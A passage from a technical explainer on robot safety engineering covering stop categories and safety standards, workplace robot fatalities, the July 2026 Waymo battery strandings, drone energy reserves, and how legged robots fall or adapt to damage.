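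An arm keeps moving until it has detected a contact and then braked. With an observer gain of 25 per second, a steady 100-newton contact at 0.8 metres triggers the alarm in the example after 19 milliseconds if the model is exact, and after 45 milliseconds if the model error opposes the contact. A tool moving at 2 metres per second travels 9 centimetres in those 45 milliseconds and another 40 centimetres while braking at 5 m/s². At that speed, detection would probably not protect a person with a wall behind them. At 0.25 metres per second, the tool travels less than 2 centimetres in total.

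### Stopping the arm

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop.

| Stop category | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once, so that brakes or friction stop the arm |
| 1 | Uses the motors to stop the arm under control, then cuts the power |
| 2 | Uses the motors to stop the arm under control and keeps them powered |

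Category 0 depends least on working electronics because it needs neither the motors nor their control software. But the arm may leave its planned path, and repeated hard braking strains the gears. Category 1 keeps the arm on its path as long as the controller and motors work. Category 2 allows a quick restart, but the arm could move if the controller failed, so a separate safety function must check that it stays still. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The choice is harder for a legged robot, which may fall over when it loses power.

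A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button when something has gone wrong, while a light curtain, gate switch or contact monitor can trigger a protective stop automatically during normal work. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, gives the protective stop a higher default reliability level than the emergency stop, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. This makes sense because people who walk through a light curtain many times a day rely on it every time, while the emergency button is a backup. The 2025 edition of the standard also requires a "normal stop" for occasions such as the end of a shift, partly so that workers don't use the emergency button for this.

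A stationary arm can still hurt someone it has trapped, because its brakes hold it in place. The contents list in BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the standard's first part, includes a clause on moving the robot without drive power.

### Faults in the safety circuits

Safety circuits need their own monitors because a protective stop is useless if the circuit that triggers it has failed. A failed light curtain does not disrupt normal production, so people may not discover the fault until someone walks through the curtain.

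ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades them by performance level, from "a" (the lowest) to "e". Level d allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the circuit unable to do its job. The standard also defines categories of circuit design, which are separate from the stop categories. In a category 2 circuit, one channel performs the safety function and a separate device tests it at intervals, so a fault can remove protection until the next test. A category 3 circuit still works after any single fault, normally because it has two channels. For example, a gate switch might have two contacts that should always agree. If they disagree for half a second, the robot stops and will not restart until someone has repaired the switch.

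Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that such tests detect, weighted by how often each occurs. If a channel fails dangerously once in 62 years on average, its dangerous failure rate is about 1.8 per million hours. Tests with 90% coverage leave about 0.18 per million hours undetected.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d with a category 3 circuit, or an equivalent. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the 2025 edition still accepts this but also allows a category 2 circuit at level d if its probability of dangerous failure is below 0.443 in a million per hour, or about once in 258 years of continuous use. According to a calculation in ELE Times, a category 2 circuit can meet this limit with the 62 years and 90% coverage in the example. The limit is higher than 0.18 in a million partly because the testing device can also fail.

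The new option could make robots cheaper, and one well-tested channel may be more reliable than two poor ones. But the new option depends on estimates of how often components fail, whereas a category 3 circuit withstands a single fault even if those estimates are wrong. Two channels can still fail together if they share a defect, as with the drones' sensors.

The 2025 edition also sets easier requirements for a class of weak robots. A Class I robot has moving parts of at most 10 kilograms, moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second and can press with no more than 50 newtons, all without relying on safety functions. Its safety functions need only level b, which a single unmonitored channel can reach. In *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025), Nelson Shea, who is responsible for product compliance at the robot maker Universal Robots, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new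 first part, compared with just a few in 2011. She says every manufacturer has gaps to close.

The momentum observer can make an arm gentler and reduce damage when it runs on an ordinary controller, but under these rules it can't count as a safety function unless its sensors, computer and software reach the required performance level. Gearbox monitoring mostly falls outside the rules because the standard's clause on fault detection is in its section on safety functions.

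### Deaths and injuries

The first person killed by a robot in the United States was a car plant worker, struck in 1979 by an arm that retrieved parts. The arm kept running, and nobody found him for 30 minutes. A contact monitor would probably have stopped the arm and raised an alarm, though it might not have saved him.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power hit the victim. The records mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 cases. Layne does not report how the two groups overlap, but the totals imply that between 8 and 17 people died after a moving robot hit them in cases with no mention of maintenance. Better self-monitoring could have prevented at most that many deaths in ordinary operation, and probably fewer, because a large arm can kill before it stops.

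In at least 15 of the other deaths, a robot moved under its own power during maintenance. Some of those robots might have detected the contact, but the main protection during maintenance is to cut the power and lock the switch. Maintenance appears in 42% of the records up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones. This may not be a real increase, since the records became more detailed over the same period.

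Non-fatal injuries are more varied. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved a week or less off work. In 202 cases the robot had no power, so no monitor could have prevented the injury by stopping it. About a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as lifting parts, and a tenth were for falls, slips and trips. The researchers classify 76% of the claims as collaborative, but they count applications such as welding and material handling, so these claims did not necessarily all involve the light arms sold as "cobots". Claims fell by 51% over the period. The researchers suggest that safety standards may have contributed, but manufacturing employment in Ohio also shrank.

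*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe accidents from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The momentum observer may completely miss a gripper closing on a finger, because the two jaws push in opposite directions and almost no net force reaches the arm's joints. The gripper therefore needs its own force limit or a guard.

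### A stop that brought workers into the cell

On 18 June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator, and three co-workers went into a robot's enclosure to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2016). Prosecutors said that nobody had used lockout/tagout to de-energise the machinery, The Star's *Robot crushes 20-year-old worker to death at car parts supplier's facility* (2023) reports. Under lockout/tagout, each worker who enters puts a personal padlock on the power switch, so the machine can't start until everyone has come out.

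Ajin pleaded guilty to wilfully violating a safety standard. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and $1 million to Elsea's estate, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020). A judge later upheld OSHA's citations, which brought another $1.3 million in penalties.

A more accurate contact monitor would have been a poor substitute for the padlocks. The line had already stopped, but it was unsafe because the robot still had power and could move again. A robot waiting for a sensor signal may start as soon as someone cleans or adjusts the sensor. The 2025 standard has clauses on unexpected start-up and on restart interlocks, which keep a machine stopped until someone deliberately resets it. These measures reduce the risk, but a person at the control panel may not know that a colleague is still inside.

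Elsea's task was typical of the fatal ones. Of the 17 maintenance deaths for which Layne could identify the work, 12 happened while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. People do these jobs because a machine has stopped or is about to, so false alarms can endanger workers even where the stop itself is harmless. If each of 200 robots stopped needlessly once every two weeks, workers would enter the cells about 5,200 extra times a year. Designers can avoid many of these entries by putting sensors where workers can clean them from outside the fence, and by having the robot report which sensor failed before anyone opens the gate.

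## Running out of charge: robotaxis and drones

A factory robot arm runs on mains power, but a robotaxi or drone has to keep enough energy in its battery to reach a charger or another safe place. On the night of 4 July 2026, some Waymo robotaxis in San Francisco ran out of charge while waiting in traffic, and crews had to tow them.

### The night of 4 July

More than 100,000 people had come to the north of the city to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. At 9 p.m., 66% of Uber's drivers in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge, were moving at 10 mph or less, according to an email described in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026). Uber blamed Waymo, its competitor, for blocking key roads. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos only one part of a "stew of bad things".

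It is unclear how many cars ran out of charge. Waymo declined to give numbers, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). A photo caption in that article mentions more than 30 Waymos in one blocked parking area. A witness quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) saw about 20 get stuck. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock*, reports that over a dozen seemed to be disabled. Bystanders can't easily tell a car with a flat battery from one waiting for a gap, so these counts probably include both. Waymo told KQED that many of its cars drove away once the congestion cleared, while others ran out of charge as they idled.

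One driver told NBC News that he was stuck for two hours, and Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that crews needed several hours to clear the cars.

Waymo blamed extreme congestion. In a statement to Gazetteer SF for *Take me Waymo, I’m home*, it also blamed unplanned road closures. These explain why the cars were stuck, but not why they had so little charge. Many of them were Jaguar I-PACEs, whose batteries hold about 85 kilowatt-hours. Assuming the computer, sensors and air conditioning together use 3 kilowatts, a full battery would last about 28 hours at a standstill, or 14 hours at twice that power. The cars that ran out were therefore probably already low on charge when traffic stopped.

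### Estimating the charge

A float can measure the level of petrol in a tank, but no sensor directly measures the energy left in a battery. Software has to estimate it from the current, voltage and temperature.

One method is to count the current flowing in and out. If s₀ is the charge at the start, as a fraction of a full battery, the charge now is

s = s₀ − (1/Q) ∫ I dt,

where I is the current leaving the battery and Q is its capacity. Small errors in the measured current add up over time. A car's sensor has to measure hundreds of amps, so an offset of half an amp hardly matters on the road. A car idling at 3 kilowatts on a 400-volt battery draws only 7.5 amps, though, and the same offset then makes the count wrong by 7%.

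The count also depends on the battery's capacity, which shrinks with age. Suppose a fully charged battery has lost 15% of its capacity and the software still uses the original value. After the battery has delivered half of its original capacity, the software shows 50% charge remaining, but the true figure is 41%.

Voltage provides a second estimate of the remaining charge. A typical lithium-ion cell at rest falls from 4.2 volts when full to about 3 volts when empty. Under load, the voltage drops further, by the current times the cell's internal resistance. If a drone draws 20 amps through a cell with a resistance of 5 milliohms, the voltage drops by 0.1 volts. In the middle of the range, one percentage point of charge changes the voltage by perhaps 7 millivolts, so ignoring this drop would make the charge look about 14 points too low. Cold weather can double the resistance, and ageing raises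 it too, so the software has to correct for both.

A Kalman filter, the program that estimated the drone's height in an earlier example, can combine the two methods. The battery engineer Gregory Plett described this use of it in 2004. The filter predicts the charge by counting current and then corrects the prediction with the voltage, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the count gives 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the voltage indicates 42% with a standard deviation of 5. The weight on the voltage is

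3² / (3² + 5²) ≈ 0.26,

so the new estimate is 50 − 0.26 × 8, or about 48%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

In laboratory tests, such filters often estimate charge to within a few percentage points, but they tend to do worse with old or cold batteries. Repeated voltage readings don't remove the error if the filter interprets them all using the same wrong value for resistance. A battery may also be unable to deliver the energy it still holds. When a drone near the end of its charge draws a burst of power to climb, the voltage can drop below the minimum its motors need.

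### How much to keep in reserve

A machine should set off for a safe place while the following still holds:

E > R + D + zσ

E is the estimated energy in the battery, R is the energy needed to reach the safe place and stop there, and D is the energy a delay in setting off would use. The standard deviation σ covers errors in both E and R, and z is the number of standard deviations the designer allows for.

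In an example with assumed figures, a drone with a 100 watt-hour (Wh) battery is flying away from its base with a wind of 6 metres per second behind it. The drone uses 200 watts, flies at 12 metres per second through the air, and is 3 kilometres from its base. On the way back, the headwind reduces its speed over the ground to 6 metres per second, so the flight takes 500 seconds instead of the 250 it would take in still air.

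If a drone delays turning back by 30 seconds, it flies another 540 metres from home. Flying that distance back against the wind takes 90 seconds, so the delay adds two minutes to the flight in total.

The charge estimate has a standard deviation of 3 Wh. The wind forecast has a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and a headwind stronger by that amount would add 5.6 Wh to the return. Together these give a standard deviation (σ) of about 6.3 Wh.

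| Energy needed | Wh |
|---|---|
| Flying 3 km against the wind | 27.8 |
| One minute to descend and land | 3.3 |
| 30-second delay | 6.7 |
| Margin for error (z = 2) | 12.7 |
| Total | 50.5 |

The drone has to turn back with half its charge left, although it needed only about 9 Wh to fly the 3 kilometres out. If it turned back with 30 Wh left, it would reach its base with 2.2 Wh even without any delay, which is less than it needs to land.

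With z = 2, about one in 44 flights that turned back at the limit would run out of energy, which is far too many for a delivery service. Reducing this to one in 1,000 would require raising the total to about 57 Wh. The real risk is somewhat higher, because strengthening the headwind by a given amount increases energy use more than weakening it by the same amount reduces it. If the wind reached 12 metres per second, the drone could not get home however much charge it had, and would have to land elsewhere.

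### Why waiting in traffic is different

On a steady flight home, the drone's spare energy stays the same, because each watt-hour it uses reduces the energy it still needs by one watt-hour. A car in gridlock uses energy without getting closer to its charger, so its spare energy falls.

Suppose a robotaxi has 12 kWh left, about 14% of a full battery, and is 5 kilometres from a charger. Suppose also that driving there takes 2 kWh, the operator adds a 4 kWh margin for error, and the car uses 3 kilowatts while standing still.

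| Time in gridlock | Energy left | Reserve for 5 km | Spare energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 h | 12 kWh | 6 kWh | 6 kWh |
| 1 h | 9 kWh | 6 kWh | 3 kWh |
| 2 h | 6 kWh | 6 kWh | 0 |
| 3 h | 3 kWh | 6 kWh | −3 kWh |
| 4 h | 0 | 6 kWh | −6 kWh |

A monitor that bases the reserve on distance correctly raises its alarm after two hours, when the car has just enough energy for the drive plus the margin, but the car can't leave. To be useful, the reserve would also have to include the energy the car might use while waiting. Allowing for a four-hour wait adds 12 kWh and raises the reserve to 18 kWh, or 21% of a full battery. A car with 12 kWh would then have gone to charge before it reached the crowd.

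The point of no return is the last moment at which the machine can still reach safety. For a drone it depends on charge, distance and wind, and for a robotaxi it also depends on the roads, which may become impassable long before the charge runs low. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars were struggling with the growing traffic even before the fireworks began and were stuck in travel lanes by the end of the show (quoted in KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*, 2026). Cars with little charge therefore probably needed to leave before the fireworks, when their batteries might not yet have triggered an alarm.

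The mayor had warned of delays, so this jam was not a complete surprise, though it is hard to predict how long a jam will last. In a letter, he complained that Waymo's cars obstructed traffic "despite advanced coordination", as Chang (2026) summarized it in the *Executive Director's Report* for the county's transportation authority. Sending a car away early costs the company some fares, but a car that stays and runs out of charge can block a bus or a fire engine.

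A car that is already stuck can save energy by switching off the air conditioning if it has no passengers. Switching off its sensors and computer would save more, but the car couldn't then move when a gap opened, so this makes sense only once it has parked out of the way. It should also keep enough energy to get there. At 0.25 kWh per kilometre, driving 100 metres to a kerb takes only 0.025 kWh, but the software would have to start the move well before the estimated charge reached zero because the estimate could be wrong.

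Once the battery is flat, people have to move the car. The mayor's letter mentions reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff "did not work as designed" (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

Lurie wants the state to make companies show, before they operate at major events, that their cars won't remain stranded in travel lanes, and to show it through testing rather than live deployment. A company could easily test battery drain by leaving a car running in a depot for several hours and measuring how much charge it lost. Testing whether the company would withdraw its cars in time would be harder, because that depends on traffic forecasts and on the people who run the fleet.

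### Warning, return and landing

Drone autopilots usually respond to a low battery in stages. An operator can set PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, to warn the pilot at 15% charge, fly home at 7% and land wherever it is at 5%. These percentages are the default thresholds. Landing in an unplanned place is risky, but less risky than falling when the battery runs out.

Fixed battery percentages work best close to home. At 7%, the drone in the example could fly for 126 seconds and cover about 750 metres against the wind. PX4 can also compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to return. By default, it multiplies the return time by 1.1 and adds 100 seconds. The example drone's return time would be 560 seconds if the estimate correctly included the headwind and the landing, so the drone would turn back with 716 seconds of flight left, or about 40 Wh. It could then cope with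 the 30-second delay or with a headwind 1 metre per second stronger, but not with both.

ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, responds by default only after the voltage has been low for 10 seconds, so a brief dip during a climb doesn't cause a false alarm. Many drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI calculate the charge they need to get home and, when the battery falls to that level, start to return after a countdown that the pilot can cancel. If there is only enough charge left to descend, the drone lands, and the pilot can steer it away from obstacles but can't cancel the landing. This stricter limit makes sense because cancelling the landing would probably cause a crash, while a pilot who cancels the return may still have time to reconsider.

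A robotaxi could have similar stages. It might stop accepting passengers at one charge level, drive to a charger at a lower one, and park in the nearest safe place at the lowest. As the gridlock example shows, these thresholds would have to be higher when traffic was likely to get worse.

### Guaranteeing a return to the charger

*Eclares* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for checking that a robot can get back to its charger before it commits to more work. The robot surveys an area repeatedly and recharges between trips. At regular intervals, a planner proposes the next stretch of the survey. The method adds a route from the end of that stretch to the charger and simulates the whole trip. If the robot would arrive with at least a minimum charge, it commits to the trip. Otherwise, it keeps following the last trip that passed the check, which also ends at the charger.

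Suppose the robot has 20 Wh and must reach the charger with at least 2 Wh left. The next stretch takes 2 Wh and the return from its end takes 15, so the robot would arrive with 3 Wh and the program allows the stretch. The robot now has 18 Wh. Another stretch would take 2 Wh and the return from there 15.5, leaving only 0.5 Wh, so the program rejects it and the robot returns to the charger, arriving with 3 Wh. As long as the first stretch passes the check, the robot always has a route to the charger that it has enough energy to complete.

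The researchers demonstrated the method in a simulated survey. *meSch*, a later work by members of the same group, extended it to several robots that take turns using one charger, with tests in simulation and on real robots. The guarantee holds only if the energy model is accurate enough and the route home stays open. A robotaxi could use the same check if its simulated return included a long wait in traffic. The operator would have to choose how long a wait to allow for, and a longer jam would still leave the car stranded.

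## Legged robots: adapting to damage and falling with less harm

A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power, whereas a robotaxi with a flat battery blocks the road but stays upright. The robot's motors have to keep correcting its balance even when it stands still, so cutting the power can't make it safe, just as it can't for a drone in flight. Designers can prepare the robot to stop and fall with less harm, or train it to keep walking despite damage.

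### Why cutting the power is dangerous

The emergency stop on Kangaroo, a two-legged research robot, cuts power to every motor at once. The robot then collapses under its own weight, according to the Kangaroo documentation's *Emergency Halt Procedure*. Users are supposed to hang it from a crane or support it some other way before pressing the button, which is practical in a laboratory but not in a warehouse.

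A larger robot is more dangerous when it falls. Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026 for factory and warehouse work, weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall, according to the Chinese news report *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (凤凰网, 2026). If it toppled stiffly from a lean of 5 degrees, like a uniform pole of that height, it would fall for about 1.3 seconds and its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (26 km/h). If its legs went limp, it would land closer to its feet but could still crush someone there.

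Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* argues that when cutting a legged robot's power makes it fall, the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. That depends on the hazard. The fall is clearly worse than letting the robot knock over a box, but cutting the power may still be the better choice if the robot is crushing someone's arm.

Some robots use damping instead, in which the joints resist movement but no longer follow commands. The emergency stop on the RBQ, a four-legged robot, works this way, according to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*. Damping should let a robot sink rather than drop, but it does not keep a two-legged robot balanced.

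### What working humanoids do

Agility's third-generation Digit originally had only a remote emergency stop as certified protection. The company then added an external safety controller, but a communication problem could make the robot fall, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*. Cutting power when a safety signal disappears is a sensible default for an arm with brakes, but on a two-legged robot it can turn a minor communication fault into an accident.

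Digit later gained a category 1 stop, in which the motors bring the robot to rest before they lose power. It also gained a safety computer that meets performance level d, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports. Digit 5 can stop or sit down when its sensors detect a person nearby, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

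These accounts are Agility's own descriptions, not test results. The company has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers, so those hours are weak evidence about safety next to people. Sitting down also requires working legs, so a robot that detects a failed knee motor may be unable to crouch and needs another fallback.

Even a healthy robot can't always stop safely in mid-stride, but humanoids typically carry out the same fixed stopping movement without checking whether it will work. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes *Safe-Stop*, a method that adds this check. One network learns to bring the robot to a stop, and another learns from those attempts to estimate the probability of success from the robot's current state. If a safe stop seems infeasible, the robot switches to damping.

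### ISO 25785-1

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced on legs or wheels. It will cover robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not household robots.

The standard is still a committee draft. ISO lists it at stage 30.20, which means the responsible committee has begun consulting on it. The next version, a draft International Standard, needs approval from at least 75% of the national members that vote, and the final draft must meet the same threshold in another vote (ISO, 2025). Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. Publication is therefore due around mid-2028.

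Humanoids may leave their enclosures before then. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected this within 18 months, by about April 2028. Agility proposed the standard, and people from Agility and Boston Dynamics help lead the US delegation, according to Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*. They probably know better than most how these robots fail, but their employers benefit from requirements their own products can meet.

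### Predicting a fall

When a robot can't avoid falling, it can still use the time before impact to reduce the damage. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a fall predictor for the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. The predictor is a small neural network that retains information from earlier readings and classifies the robot as safe or falling 50 times a second. It uses the tilt and rotation speed of the pelvis and the angle and speed of every joint, all from sensors the robot already has.

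To train the predictor, the researchers simulated 81,920 walks with disturbances such as pushes, slips, trips and control delays. Because it is hard to say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall, they labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and only the last fraction of a second before impact as falling, and left out the period between. The table shows how the choice of labels affected the predictor.

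| Readings labelled as falling | Stable readings misclassified | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Last 0.1 s | 0.04% | 0.29 s |
| Last 0.2 s | 0.06% | 0.41 s |
| Last 0.4 s | 0.16% | 0.70 s |
| Last third, with no period left out | 4.1% | 1.22 s |

Even these low error rates could cause many false alarms, because a robot produces 180,000 readings an hour. At 0.06%, about 108 stable readings an hour would be mistaken for falls. The real rate of false alarms should be lower, because errors probably come in clusters and the simulated walks contained far more stumbling than normal work does. Push tests on the real robot produced no false alarms, but the paper does not give the number of pushes.

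A false alarm is harmful here because the robot responds by falling deliberately. Requiring five readings in a row that indicate a fall would filter out brief errors, but it would delay the response by 0.08 seconds, about a fifth of a 0.41-second warning. The remaining third of a second is enough for the robot to turn and tuck in its hands, but hardly enough for a person to step aside, since people need about a quarter of a second to start moving after a warning sound.

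### Falling with less damage

Once the predictor raises an alarm, a second policy takes over from the walking controller. It lowers the pelvis, braces with the elbows and turns the hands away from the floor. In training, a blow to the head or hands counted 2,000 times as heavily as an equal blow to the torso. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that any broken part can put a commercial robot out of service, whereas a person might sacrifice an arm to save their head.

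Meng and colleagues tested the policy in more than 5,000 simulated falls.

| Response to the fall | Average peak contact force | Contact with head or hands |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Damping | 3,138 N | 56% |
| *SafeFall* | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

The headline figure for *SafeFall* is a 68% reduction in peak contact force compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. The reduction is 59% compared with damping, a more realistic alternative.

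The 68% figure comes from simulation, although the abstract presents it as a result on the G1. On the real robot, the researchers measured peak impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts. It was 286 newton-seconds with *SafeFall* and 367 with damping, a 22% reduction that is encouraging but does not confirm the 68%. The force could have fallen by more than 22%, because a longer impact delivers the same impulse with less force. For example, stopping a 35-kilogram body moving at 4 metres per second takes an impulse of 140 newton-seconds. The average force is 7,000 newtons if the impact lasts 20 milliseconds, but only a third of that if bracing and rolling stretch it to 60 milliseconds.

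The policy works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, but falls on stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. It also protects only the robot, so an arm that swings out to break the fall could hit someone who would otherwise have been out of reach. A robot that works near people would need a policy that also accounts for their positions, and it might sometimes have to fall onto its cameras to avoid them.

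### Adapting to damage

A robot that can keep walking after damage doesn't have to fall. *Robots That Can Adapt like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) was an influential early demonstration, using a six-legged robot. Before the robot was damaged, a program used a simulation of the intact robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits. Each gait was the fastest the program had found for a particular pattern of leg use, such as rarely putting the left front foot on the ground.

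After the researchers damaged the robot, for instance by removing a leg, it tried a promising gait from the map and measured its speed. If the gait was slow, the program lowered its predictions for similar gaits too. It then chose another gait, favouring those with high predicted speeds or uncertain predictions. The search ended when the best gait tested so far reached 90% of the highest speed predicted for any gait in the map.

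Suppose the map predicts 0.32 metres per second for gait A, 0.31 for the similar gait B and 0.27 for gait C, which hardly uses the damaged leg. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, so the program lowers its prediction for B to 0.08. The robot then tries C and reaches 0.25. If no other prediction is above 0.27, the search ends, because 0.25 is more than 90% of 0.27, and the robot has not needed to find out which leg is damaged.

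The real robot usually found a working gait in less than two minutes. A six-legged robot can make a few bad attempts because it is unlikely to fall over, but a humanoid might fall on its first attempt, so it has to adapt within a step or two.

Newer controllers adapt while the robot is walking. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot, in simulations where one joint motor suddenly weakened or failed. During training, a second network received the true state of every joint, and the policy learned to reproduce that network's internal summary from recent sensor readings and commands. Adding one reading from 20 milliseconds earlier gave most of the benefit of a longer history, so the policy can respond to a fault almost immediately.

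The policy also adjusts how often the robot steps, because a heavy robot can't rely on the rapid corrective steps that a small one uses. In simulation, the robot often switched to walking on three legs after a knee failure but kept using a leg with a failed hip motor. The real Kyon kept walking on flat ground after its left rear knee lost power, so the method can work outside simulation, but a demonstration with one type of fault isn't enough to estimate reliably how often it would fail.

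In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) explicitly estimate each joint's remaining strength as a health value. A joint with a health of 1 carries out commands fully, one with 0.5 delivers half the commanded action, and one with 0 does nothing. A network estimates these values from the last ten sets of observations and commands, and the policy uses them to shift work to stronger joints.

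They tested the method in simulation on the four-legged Go2 and the two-legged Cassie, weakening or disabling one to eight of twelve joints. The scores below are total rewards, not fall rates, and depend on how well the robot follows its commands.

| Robot and terrain | Trained without faults | Trained with faults | Trained with faults and health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
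| Go2, rough | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie, flat | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Cassie, rough | 16.9 | 20.6 | 38.3 |

Training with faults helped only a little unless the policy also had an estimate of which joints were weak. The method beat the controller trained without faults in 84% of Cassie's fault conditions. The researchers have not yet tested it on a real robot.

### When compensation hides damage

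The best argument for adapting is that a robot that stays upright can leave a place where a fall would do harm. If a knee weakens on a staircase or beside a person, the robot can walk to an open area and lie down there. Gravina and colleagues likewise say that a damaged robot should at least be able to reach a safe state.

A controller that compensates well can hide growing damage. If the robot still walks at the commanded speed, a monitor that checks only speed will raise no alarm, even as the other joints wear faster. When a 68-kilogram robot stands on four legs, each leg carries about 167 newtons on average. On three legs, each carries about 222 newtons, a third more. In the same posture, the motors then need about a third more torque and produce about 78% more heat in their windings, because that heat rises with the square of the torque. One motor failure could therefore lead to another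 when the robot has no spare leg left.

Gravina and colleagues' policy outputs joint positions and a stepping frequency, but no warning that a motor has failed. An operator might learn of the fault only from the robot's limp. A robot that can still walk to a repair bay may also be too damaged to do its job, such as carrying heavy boxes. *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of legged robots with arms, points out that a leg fault can make the arm less stable and limit its reach.

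The remedy is to monitor how hard the robot is compensating. Zhang and colleagues' health estimates could serve as the measure. They used the estimates only to control the robot and did not test them as an alarm, but a program could easily compare each one with a threshold. Motor current and temperature would provide further evidence. A heavy load or a slope can also increase the effort, so the monitor should compare each leg with the others and with its own past performance on similar ground. A load in the middle of the back affects all four legs, while a failing knee mainly affects one.

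Compensating for a weak joint can also make the weakness harder to detect. A joint at half strength delivers only 10 newton-metres when commanded to produce 20, which is an obvious shortfall. But if the policy spares the joint and commands only 2, the shortfall is 1 newton-metre, which may be indistinguishable from noise. Like a factory arm, the robot could solve this by making a short test movement with each joint, in its case while sitting or lying down.

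A limp may also make the fall predictor less accurate. Meng and colleagues had to retrain theirs when they switched the robot to a different walking style, although the falling policy still worked. A predictor trained only on healthy walking may therefore give false alarms or miss real falls after damage, when the robot is most likely to fall. Including damaged robots in the training data would probably help.

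A robot's response to damage should depend on how fast the damage is growing as well as how bad it is. A joint that has stayed at 70% of its strength for a month can probably wait for the next service. If its strength has dropped from 90% to 70% in ten minutes, it will reach 30% in another twenty at the same rate, so the robot should put down its load and go somewhere it can safely lie down while it can still walk.

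## Failure detectors for robots run by learned policies

A robot with undamaged joints and a full battery can still drop a bowl because its policy chose the wrong movement. Researchers have no equation that gives the correct movement for comparison, so they look for signs of failure in the policy's internal calculations, its planned movements and video of the task.

Such detectors matter most for vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A VLA can attempt many tasks, including ones it wasn't trained on. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rates of recent VLAs at up to 80 to 90% on tasks from their training, but only 30 to 60% on new ones.

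### How a learned policy fails

Most of these policies learn to imitate demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through a task. The policy plans perhaps a dozen movements, the robot carries out the first few, and the policy plans again from a new image. If the scene differs from the demonstrations, the first movements may be slightly wrong. The next image then shows the arm in a position that no demonstration contained, which makes the next plan worse. These errors can build up until the robot can't recover.

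A robot may keep moving smoothly while it fails at its task. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested an arm run by π0, a widely used vision-language-action model (VLA), on putting a ball into an open drawer. When the drawer closed mid-task, the arm carried on as before and failed. When the researchers took the ball out of the gripper and put it back on the table, the empty gripper kept moving towards the drawer.

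The unfamiliarity of a scene only partly predicts whether a policy will fail. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, trained a policy to close a box with two simulated mobile robots. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts with familiar boxes and 41% of attempts with boxes of unfamiliar sizes and proportions. A monitor that stopped the robots at every unfamiliar box would interrupt the 41% of those attempts that would have succeeded, and it would miss the 9% of attempts with familiar boxes that failed.

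### Distance from the training data

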